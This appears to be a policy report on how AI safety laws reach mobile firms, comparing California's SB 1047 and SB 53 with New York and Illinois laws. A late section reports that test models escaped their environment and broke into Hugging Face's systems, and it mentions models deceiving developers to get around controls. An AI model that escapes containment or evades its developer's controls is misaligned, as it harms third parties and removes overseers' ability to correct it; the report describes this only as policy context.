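# AI safety rules and firms that can move: regulatory strength, jurisdiction shopping and innovation

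## How national AI rules reach firms that work in many countries

AI safety rules are legal duties on the companies that build or sell artificial intelligence, meant to reduce the chance that a system does serious harm. They may require a company to test a model before release, publish a plan for managing its risks, or report accidents to a public body. Most such practices are still voluntary. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and only a few jurisdictions that had begun to turn such practices into law.

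Legislatures write AI safety laws for one state, one country or, in the European case, one union of countries, but the companies work across these borders. A developer can register in one place, employ its engineers in another, rent computers in a third and sell everywhere. This makes regulatory arbitrage possible, which means arranging a business so that a stricter rule no longer applies to it while its activity continues much as before. Jurisdiction shopping is a form of arbitrage in which the firm picks the country, state or regulator whose rules suit it.

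Governments have two conflicting fears about strict AI rules. The first is that a strict rule will send a developer abroad. The country would then lose jobs and research and may be no safer, since its citizens can still use a model made elsewhere over the internet. The second is that fear of losing the developer will keep the rule too weak to reduce the risk. How far either fear is justified depends a good deal on the rule's nexus, the link that brings a firm under a law.

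### What a frontier developer consists of

A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Its legal seat, staff, chips, model weights, capital and customers can be in different countries. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is a convenient example because it had to describe itself in detail when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026.

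A company's legal seat is mostly a formality. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Delaware as its state of incorporation and San Francisco as its head office address. A company can usually change its place of incorporation by filing documents, holding a vote and paying tax, without moving its staff. This would be harder for Anthropic than for most companies because it is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of its board. Company law in the new jurisdiction would have to permit the same arrangement.

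People are slower to move. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's headcount at about 5,300, which is very small for a company that took in $16.3 billion in six months. Moving 5,300 people is a smaller job than moving a car factory, but losing some of them in the move would hurt more, because revenue per employee is $6.6 million (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*).

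AI developers get access to chips through contracts. Fried reports that Anthropic has $637 billion of computing commitments, with minimum payments due however little of the capacity it uses, and Rijo counts at least $269 billion owed to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Contracts of this size tie a developer to its suppliers for years, but much less firmly to a place, since the big cloud companies run data centres in many countries and can send a computing job to any of them that has room. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on using cloud companies as a point of control over AI, therefore warns that developers may relocate their businesses or simply move their workloads to places with lower standards. Some contracts are also easier to leave. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing may reach $3.1 billion a month, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

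The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the easiest part to move because they are files. A company can copy them to another continent over a network, and whoever holds them can run the model. A rival can also copy some of a model's ability without the weights through distillation, which involves querying the model a very large number of times and training its own model on the answers. Between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its terms or policies, and Fried notes that some outside experts attribute much of that revenue to distillation.

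Capital moves almost as freely. According to Rijo, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. A lack of money would therefore not stop it from opening offices elsewhere.

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese wire item on the company's IPO documents. That is roughly $1.5 billion of its $4.6 billion revenue, for all foreign countries combined. A developer that moves its headquarters, staff and servers to escape a rule still has to sell to the same customers in the same places, so moving does not help it escape a rule that applies to selling.

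### Four kinds of nexus

A legislature can tie a safety duty to the company's seat, to the sale, to the chips or to the origin of the technology.

A seat rule binds companies registered or headquartered in the territory. It is simple to enforce because the managers, documents and bank accounts are within reach of the local courts. However, it does not bind foreign competitors, so home firms bear a cost that those competitors do not, which gives them a reason to move abroad.

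A sales rule applies to anyone who offers a product to people in the territory, wherever the seller is based. The European Union's AI Act works this way, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives this intended reach as the reason the Act requires foreign providers to appoint a representative inside the EU. A sales rule does not cover a model that nobody sells in the territory. A developer may train a dangerous system and use it only internally, or sell it only in other countries, and the harm may still cross the border.

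A rule on chips reaches a firm through the place where its computation happens. The duty may fall on the developer or on the owner of the data centre. *Governing Through the Cloud* favours giving a role to the owners, who can keep records of large customers, verify what those customers do and cut them off. *Beyond Training* (2026) looks at the same idea for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. It finds seven measures that a national regulator could order directly, including identity checks on customers, limits on the rate of queries and an off-switch. These measures bind a cooperative company inside the territory, but not a state that runs a model on its own machines or a foreign provider that does not sell into the country. A determined actor can also move its inference abroad instead of complying.

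The last link is the origin of the technology, meaning where someone developed it or its components. Export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons, often depend on this origin. Moving a firm does not change where its technology was developed, so this is the link that matters when developers take their work with them, as the Chinese founders of Manus, a maker of AI agents, did. Officials then have to decide how much of a product must come from a country before the whole product counts as coming from there, which is hard for software that engineers rewrite every month.

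Many laws combine two or more of these links. Many also contain a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which duties apply. The threshold determines which models a law covers, but not which firms the country can hold to that law.

### What firms do, and what governments do next

A firm that faces a new duty can comply, either in the one territory or everywhere. It can also restructure, changing its business just enough to break the link that triggers the duty. For example, it can have a subsidiary sign the contracts, have a partner handle sales or run its servers in another country. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* describes firms that operate from permissive jurisdictions and reach restrictive ones through intermediaries. An AI developer may already have such intermediaries. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud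 marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Whether selling through a marketplace helps a firm escape a duty depends on whether the law binds the developer, the marketplace or both.

The firm can also withhold a product from the territory or leave it. Google pulled out of China rather than comply with its censorship laws, an example given by law and technology scholars Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who model the contest between regulators and AI companies as a game. The firm can relocate its headquarters and staff, or threaten to take any of these steps while the law is still a draft. Making the threat costs almost nothing, and if it works, the firm avoids the expense of moving.

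The game has three main steps. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies choose between compliance and evasion. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or extends the law's reach, for instance to conduct abroad that has effects at home. After that, a company that still objects can withdraw from the market. "Evasion" must include companies lawfully rearranging their business to avoid the rules as well as breaking them, since the government may respond by widening the law.

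Four outcomes are possible inside one country. The government may not regulate, because the harm looks small, enforcement costs too much or the industry has captured the regulator. Companies may comply and adapt. Some may comply while others evade the rules, which happens when the government lacks the skill or the will to close the gaps, or needs foreign help to do so. Or companies may withdraw from the country, which protects citizens from the product's harms but also deprives them of its benefits.

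A firm's choice at the second step depends on what it expects at the third. Lancieri and colleagues put this in words: compliance is likelier when evasion costs more than compliance, or when companies fear a tougher response later. In symbols, let *c* be the cost of complying, *e* the cost of evading, *p* the chance that the government extends its reach and *f* the fine it then imposes. If the market is worth keeping, an evader that the government catches up with pays the fine and has to comply after all, so the firm complies from the start when

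*c* < *e* + *p*(*f* + *c*).

In an invented example, complying costs a firm $200 million, evading costs $10 million and the fine is $100 million. If the government responds to evasion, the firm must pay the fine and the cost of complying. The firm then complies only if it thinks the chance of a response is above 63%. If the fine rises to $300 million, that threshold falls to 38%. A government with a reputation for following through can therefore get firms to comply without ever having to respond. Firms will mostly evade strict rules if the government has no inspectors.

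Lancieri's *AI regulation* (2025), the source of this model, describes a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage and regulatory fragmentation when many governments regulate at once. A government that applies its law only at home and tolerates evasion leaves room for arbitrage. If every government instead applies its law abroad, a developer may face a dozen laws for the same AI system, and where these conflict it has to build separate versions or give up some markets. Countries with similar interests may respond by forming clubs with common rules, but Lancieri also sees a pull towards isolation because the stakes are high and countries' interests differ.

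Fragmented rules also hinder innovation, and they affect some firms more than others. An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that uncoordinated regulation, rather than regulation itself, stifles innovation, because firms leave countries where compliance is too complex and eventually only large firms can afford to operate everywhere. Völkerrechtsblog makes a similar point about start-ups and adds that divergent rules make arbitrage worthwhile, since a firm can only shop among jurisdictions that differ. Under many national regimes, large firms may therefore pay for legal advice in every country while more mobile firms avoid strict rules by moving.

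### Race to the bottom or Brussels effect

There are two opposite predictions about where this competition leads. One is a race to the bottom, in which each government loosens its rules a little to attract or keep firms that want light regulation. Other governments follow, and all end with weaker rules than any of them would have chosen alone. Lancieri and colleagues read the American executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several of the previous administration's safety measures, as a signal inviting companies to shift operations to the United States.

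The opposite prediction, that a strict jurisdiction leads others to raise their standards, began with car emissions. Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* retells the story from the political scientist David Vogel, who coined the term "California effect" in 1995. In 1970 Congress allowed California to set stricter emission standards than the rest of the country. In 1990 Congress raised the national standards to California's level and let the state go further again, and by 1994 twelve eastern states were asking to adopt the new Californian rules.

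The legal scholar Anu Bradford applied the idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), arguing that the EU exports its standards without treaties or the cooperation of other states. In what she calls the de facto Brussels effect, firms follow EU rules worldwide because one standard is cheaper than several and the EU market is too valuable to leave. The de jure Brussels effect occurs when foreign governments then copy the rules, sometimes because their own exporters already comply and lobby for it.

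In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) sets out five conditions for the effect. Three concern the jurisdiction, which must have a large consumer market, the regulatory capacity to write and enforce rules, and the political will to make them strict. A fourth is that the target of the rule must be inelastic, meaning that it cannot move away. Consumers meet this condition but capital does not. Bradford thinks this helps explain why the EU, which regulates consumer goods and the environment, has exported more rules than the United States, whose main target in recent decades was finance.

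The fifth condition is that the firm's production is non-divisible, and Bradford says it matters most to the analysis. If a firm can cheaply make one version for the strict market and another for the rest, the strict rule affects only the strict market. Sometimes the law prevents this split. A global merger, for example, cannot go ahead in some countries and not in others. In other cases the technology prevents it, or the savings from making one product at scale are too large to give up. Some firms also keep a single standard to protect their reputation, because they do not want to seem to value customers elsewhere less than Europeans.

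AI fits the condition on a rule's territorial reach well. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) points out that a wider territorial scope makes the effect more likely, because it enlarges the market that a firm would have to give up. The harder condition to meet is that the product be difficult to divide between markets. Josephson estimates a chance of about 80% that Californian rules on personal data in training sets would spread beyond the state, since a developer can hardly tell which data came from Californians, and training a second model is very expensive. For a rule with a compute threshold, the estimate falls to about 20%. One reason given is that the public showed little wish to regulate large models, which is out of date now that California has a law for frontier developers, SB 53. The other reason, which still holds, is that a developer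 can save a snapshot of a model before training passes the threshold, sell the snapshot in the strict jurisdiction and keep training the model for everyone else. But customers in the strict jurisdiction then get the weaker model, and if rivals sell the full one there, the developer may lose more money than it would have spent on complying.

Bradford expects the stricter regulator to prevail wherever the five conditions hold. Lancieri and colleagues think both a Brussels effect for AI and global harmonisation are unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments treat AI as a matter of security and industrial policy. They expect countries to insist on their own rules for things like computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate selectively in other areas. The disagreement is partly about politics, which a theory of markets cannot settle. Predictions of a Brussels effect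 and of a race to the bottom also assume different rules, because the first requires a target that cannot leave the jurisdiction and the second requires one that can. A legislature determines much of whether a target can leave when it chooses the nexus that brings a firm under its rules.

### The same duty under two rules

This example, which uses invented numbers, shows the difference. A developer is headquartered in a country that is about to require independent testing of every new model. Testing and the resulting delays will cost $40 million a year, or $200 million over five years. Moving the headquarters and the necessary staff abroad would cost $120 million once. Selling in the country earns the developer $2 billion over the same five years, before subtracting the cost of the testing requirement.

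Suppose a duty to test AI models applies only to companies based in the country. Testing would cost the developer $200 million and moving would cost $120 million, so it moves. The country loses the offices, and its residents keep using the same model without the tests. Suppose instead that the same duty applies to any company that sells there. Moving no longer avoids the tests, and leaving the market would mean forgoing $2 billion, so the developer stays and runs the tests.

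The table varies the cost of the duty and adds a smaller country, where the developer earns only $150 million from sales over the five years.

| Cost of the duty over five years | Seat rule (moving costs $120 million) | Sales rule, large market ($2 billion) | Sales rule, small market ($150 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| $200 million | Moves its seat | Complies | Leaves the market |
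| $2.5 billion | Moves its seat | Leaves the market | Leaves the market |

In the large country, the nexus determines whether anyone does the tests when they cost between $120 million and $2 billion. Below that range the nexus hardly matters, and above it the developer escapes the duty under either rule. In the small country the range is only $120 million to $150 million, and if a sales rule costs more than that, the developer will withdraw its product. Small developers are in a similar position even in the large country. Much of the cost of testing is the same whatever a firm's size, so a start-up that would earn $50 million there leaves under a rule that a large rival can easily afford.

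A chips rule works like the seat rule, except that the moving cost is the cost of shifting workloads to another country's data centres, which may be far below $120 million. Under a rule based on where the technology was developed, there is no moving cost to compare, because a firm cannot change where it did its past work.

The developer pays for the move at once but pays to comply with the duty every year, so it takes three years to recover the cost of moving. A firm that expects the next parliament to repeal the law will stay and comply.

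The tests also benefit people abroad if the developer sells the tested model there. This depends on divisibility, which is whether selling different versions in different markets is practical and profitable. If the developer has tested the model for the large market and a separate untested version would cost $50 million to maintain, it will sell the tested one everywhere. If the duty also required a restriction that would lose it $300 million of sales in other countries, it would pay the $50 million and sell a separate version there.

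In practice, the cost of moving is the least reliable figure in this calculation, because the firm knows it far better than the legislature does. Suppose complying with the seat rule costs the developer $100 million and moving costs $120 million, so it would stay. If it persuades lawmakers that moving costs only $60 million, they will expect it to leave and may drop a rule it would have complied with.

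## California: the threat to leave and the law that passed

In August 2024 California's legislature was about to pass Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them, prepare to shut them down and answer in court for serious harm. Opponents warned that companies and engineers would leave the state, a threat that was easy to make and hard to check. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, a lighter law aimed at much the same companies, and by autumn 2026 two of those companies were asking the state to make it stricter.

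### The warnings and the veto

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, warned the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, in a letter that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state" (OpenAI, 2024). The letter also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California and the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In a letter published two weeks earlier, Lofgren saw "a real risk that companies will decide to incorporate in other jurisdictions" or keep their models out of California (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

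OpenAI gave no figures, named no company that planned to leave California, and did not say that it would leave. It spent most of its letter arguing instead that the federal government should handle risks such as biological and nuclear weapons, because they are matters of national security.

Incorporating elsewhere would not have exempted a company from the bill. As Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* explained, the rules would have covered any company that did business in California and met the other requirements. Keeping models away from Californians could have helped only a developer with no other business in the state, and OpenAI had other business there. An engineer who moved to Texas to work for a developer with Californian customers would still have been working under the bill. The more plausible danger was that, over time, founders might start their next companies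 elsewhere or the duties might hold back the whole industry.

Newsom (2024) began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not mention companies leaving. He objected mainly to the bill's scope. He wrote that covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large system. He rejected the view that California should leave the subject to the federal government, and said a California-only approach might well be warranted if it rested on evidence.

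The Los Angeles Times headline *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) emphasised the industry's opposition. It is hard to say how much that opposition influenced Newsom, because politicians choose which reasons to give in a veto message. The law he signed in 2025 has the same compute threshold as the vetoed bill and still leaves out small, specialised models. It covers roughly the same models but imposes much lighter duties, which suggests that the weight of the duties mattered at least as much as the scope.

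### What changed between the two bills

After the veto, academics and experts convened at Newsom's request wrote a report recommending that California take a "trust but verify" approach to regulating frontier models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains the reasoning. Regulating too early may lock in the wrong policy, but waiting too long may leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management, makes them disclose it, and gives public bodies some power to check what they disclose. The resulting evidence is supposed to inform later laws.

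The table compares *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), as passed, with the enacted text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025). AGORA is an online archive of AI laws.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 training operations and $100 million in training cost; also large fine-tuned versions costing over $10 million | More than 10^26 training operations, counting later fine-tuning |
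| Firms | Every developer of such a model, plus operators of large computing clusters | Every developer of such a model, with the heavier duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Testing | Test before release and keep records that let others repeat the tests; no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a method for assessing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise the results at release |
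| Safety plan | Written protocol, published with redactions; full copy open to the attorney general | Published framework, reviewed every year; redactions allowed |
| Audit | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None, but the framework must cover the use of outside assessors |
| Shutdown | Ability to halt training and all copies the developer controls | None |
| Liability | Attorney general may seek damages, punitive damages and court orders | Attorney general may seek civil penalties |
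| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations, where the violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

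The largest change is in testing. SB 1047 would have forbidden a release that carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and a court could have decided afterwards that the developer had judged the risk badly. Under SB 53, the developer writes its own framework and breaks the law if it doesn't follow that framework, so a developer with a vague one has little to violate. Publication puts some pressure on developers, since journalists, customers and rivals can compare their frameworks, but no official has to approve them.

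SB 53's fines are orders of magnitude smaller than SB 1047's. For a model that cost $1 billion in computation to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm and $300 million for a later one. SB 53 allows $1 million, which is about what Anthropic earned in revenue every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

Both bills address some simple forms of arbitrage. SB 1047 would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities if affiliated companies had arranged their structure to avoid liability unreasonably. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, so a large company cannot escape the heavier duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary. It also counts later fine-tuning toward the computation threshold, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting one large training effort in two.

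SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state can therefore learn about a dangerous model that nobody outside the company has used, which a rule covering only sales would miss.

The law that passed dropped the rule for data centres. SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, ask what they intended to do with it, and be able to cut them off. A cluster counted as large if it could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

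### How far a state's law can reach

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. It does not say where the training, the company or the customers must be. In practice, California can enforce the law against companies that have a presence or do business in the state, because its courts have power over them. Most leading American developers meet both conditions, so moving their headquarters to another state would do little to free them from the law.

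Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, states may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden interstate trade excessively, even where Congress has not acted. Courts inferred this doctrine from Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce among the states. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that AI bills in California and New York risk violating the doctrine because their costs in other states far outweigh their benefits at home.

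In the leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let stand a California ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers lived in crates too small to turn around in. California's voters had passed the ban, which applied wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The Court rejected the producers' argument that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. A company that chooses to sell in a state must normally follow that state's rules, so long as the rules treat local and outside sellers alike.

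The decision left two possible grounds for a challenge. The court treated laws that directly regulate transactions outside the state by people with no connection to the state as a separate case. Most of the justices also still accepted a balancing test that lets a court strike down a law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits, although the producers lost on that ground too.

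SB 53 looks fairly safe by these standards. It does not favour Californian companies, which bear much of its burden, and publishing a safety framework costs little for a company with $500 million in revenue. A Texas developer that sells to Californians is in much the same position as an Iowa pig farmer who sells pork to them. The state's claim would be weakest against a developer with no customers, staff or computers in California, though the law's wording still seems to cover one. SB 1047 was more vulnerable under the balancing test, because a Californian court could have stopped a release that the rest of the country wanted.

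Some opponents read the law differently. Frazier told the House Judiciary Committee that muddled court decisions had created a false impression that the Commerce Clause had become a looser constraint. Thierer made a political complaint in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, that one or two large states would impose their standard on the entire nation because firms everywhere would have to follow the most aggressive rules. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the 2024 warnings that companies would leave California, since leaving would gain them little if they had to follow its rules anywhere in the country. Congress could settle the matter by overriding the state laws, and SB 53 gives way wherever federal law preempts it.

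### What New York and Illinois copied and added

New York's law, the RAISE Act, began closer to SB 1047. As first passed, according to the Institute for Law & AI, it covered companies that spent at least $100 million on training. They had to publish a safety protocol and put in place "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks of disasters killing over 100 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, negotiators removed an audit requirement after months of talks heavily influenced by industry. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and later amendments brought its terms close to California's. *The new frontier*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, describes the two states as the first to impose transparency and accountability on developers of these models. KPMG's *State AI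 Safety Laws* gives January 1, 2027 as the New York act's effective date, a year after SB 53's.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as using the same core template as the other two. SB 315 has the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and, for the heavier duties, $500 million in revenue. It also shares California's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

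The main addition is an annual audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the act's framework requirements. The auditor must know frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The audit can catch a company that ignores its own framework, but it does less about a framework that is too weak, because the company still chooses most of the standard.

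Illinois also shortened the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and raised the penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. Davis Wright Tremaine lists stronger internal whistleblower channels as an addition, but SB 53 already requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel with monthly updates.

The Illinois act defines more explicitly than SB 53 what connection to the state brings a developer under the law. From 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts and paid a share of the agency's costs. The duty to file therefore depends on activity in the state, not on where the company is based. The penalty for operating without a statement is only $1,000 a day, so a large developer would file mostly because of its reputation and its other dealings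 with the state.

A critic quoted in WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* complained that the Illinois bill's audit clause violated the principle of three states following one framework in the first year of such laws. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, said that nothing in the draft would stop a next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor, and the sponsors then added rules on who could serve. NYU Stern notes that the technology lobby fought the bill without Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI had by then endorsed the three states' common framework as a basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

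This is the kind of California effect that Josephson thought unlikely for a rule with a compute threshold. It happened more because legislatures copied the law than because firms applied it voluntarily elsewhere, though firms may be doing that too. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that one developer released a voluntary governance framework designed to satisfy all three states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many frontier developers will comply with the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. A safety framework is hard to divide between markets because a company can hardly say that it protects its model weights in California but not in Texas.

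In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares the three laws and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The institute generally favours free markets, so its support suggests that disclosure has become the moderate position; the disagreement is now over the audit.

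### Whether anyone has left

No frontier developer appears to have moved out of California or withheld a model there because of SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. This conclusion is based on the absence of reported departures and on the actions of the largest firms, not on a count. Anthropic's share filing of October 2026 still listed its head office in San Francisco. In August 2026, OpenAI was asking the state to extend the law, which suggests it was not planning to escape it.

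This does not prove the 2024 warnings wrong, because they were about SB 1047, which included audits, damages and a ban on unreasonably risky releases, and which never took effect. A company that stays under a maximum fine of $1 million might still have left to avoid one of $300 million. The companies also had little to gain from leaving, because SB 53 applies to them wherever they are based, as long as they do business in California. Their staying therefore reflects the choice of nexus and the low cost of compliance more than their attachment to the state.

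Eleven months is also a short time. Companies rarely announce that they opened a research office in another state because of a disclosure law, and founders who choose Austin over San Francisco are never counted as departures. California's shares of AI jobs and investment would be more informative. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) gives figures for 2024 that can serve as a baseline. California had 15.7% of American job postings in AI, against 8.8% in Texas and 5.8% in New York, and Bay Area companies received more than half of the world's venture capital for AI and machine learning start-ups.

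Even a fall in those shares would be hard to interpret, because housing costs, taxes and the supply of electricity for data centres also affect where AI companies grow. New York and Illinois will soon have similar laws modelled on SB 53, so they cannot serve as comparison states without one. Texas could, but it differs from California in many other ways. The evidence so far supports only the narrow claim that a disclosure law with a revenue threshold did not cause any visible exodus in its first year.

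### The Hugging Face incident and the requests of 2026

SB 53's reporting rules missed an important case in their first summer. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered the law. The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

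The wording of SB 53 shows how this could happen. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, the theft or alteration of a model's weights and the loss of control over a model, count only if they lead to death or injury. The third, harm from a catastrophic risk, counts only on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth, a model deceiving its own developer, can count without any injury, but only if the deception gets around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. A break-in at another company that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion fits none of these categories well.

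The duty to publish a transparency report did not help either, because it begins when a developer makes a model available to others, and these models were still inside the company. OpenAI would have owed the state quarterly summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, but these are a poor substitute for prompt notice of a break-in.

So the law, which was meant to gather evidence for later laws, did not require companies to report some of the year's most useful evidence. SB 1047 might have required it, because its definition of an incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Incidents had to be reported within 72 hours.

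On August 21 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. The request was fairly narrow, since it matched the incident that had just embarrassed the company.

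Newsom went further in September, signing an executive order that gave a working group two months to suggest how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, including whether to require that developers be able to switch their models off. SB 1047 would have required that capability from the start.

Anthropic answered the order in a letter dated October 15. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the proposal. Independent evaluators would send their findings to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model if it seemed likely to cause a catastrophe soon. The pause could apply to internal use and continued development as well as to release. Outside auditors would work inside the leading companies, and those companies would pay into a state-run fund so that no auditor depended on a client for its fee. Large developers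 would publish risk reports at least every six months.

Anthropic was more cautious about shutdown. It agreed that every leading company should be able to turn its models off quickly, but thought a law that covered only shutdown could give false comfort. It preferred narrower steps, such as stopping one AI agent or cutting off one customer. OpenAI sent its own advice on October 20, supporting shutdown controls and in-house auditors but not court orders to block risky models.

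Between them, the two companies had endorsed versions of several duties that were lost when SB 1047 failed. They did so after their own models had escaped from tests, and when other states were adding requirements anyway. A public request commits a company to as little as a threat to leave does, and each company asked for the version that suited it. Still, the requests make the 2024 warnings that companies would leave less credible. Anthropic could easily have afforded to move, yet it proposed that a Californian court should be able to stop its work.

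### Whether the rules favour large firms

Critics attribute the companies' change of mind to self-interest. *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, makes this charge in its title and names Anthropic and OpenAI. Stokel-Walker's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026) points out that the big American labs are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models with downloadable weights erode their commercial advantage.

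The economic argument behind the charge is that compliance has fixed costs. Suppose, for illustration, that an annual audit costs $5 million. That is 1% of yearly revenue for a developer just above the $500 million line, and about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue over half a year. A rule that both must follow widens the larger firm's lead, and may help that firm even more if it only requires what the firm already does. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already voluntarily published safety frameworks, so the new costs fell mainly on firms that had not.

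People also move between the companies and the bodies that shape the rules. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's expert group and co-wrote the Carnegie report on SB 53, now works at Anthropic. Such moves are common in a field with few experts and don't prove anything improper, but they give the critics some grounds for their suspicion.

The reply is that the legislation imposes few duties on small firms. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* stressed that the bill's duties did not apply to start-ups developing less potent models. SB 53 goes further and imposes no disclosure duties on a start-up whose model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A start-up that crosses that threshold but has less than $500 million in revenue must publish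 basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses, report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. It does not need a safety framework, and the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

The reply is mostly convincing for SB 53 as it stands. It is less convincing for medium-sized competitors, which have the same duties as companies many times their size. The exemption could also shrink, because the compute threshold is fixed while computation keeps getting cheaper. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

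The charge is stronger against the 2026 proposals. Audits cost more than disclosure, and a power to block models would be harder on companies that publish their weights. A company that runs its model on its own servers can pause it when ordered and resume later, but published weights cannot be recalled, so their developer would have to settle any doubts before release. That would burden American developers of open models much more than a Chinese lab with no business in California, whose weights Americans can download from someone else.

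## One federal rule in place of many state laws

A company that cannot escape California's law by moving can still ask Congress to replace it through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The White House, members of both parties and AI companies have all proposed versions of this since 2025, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

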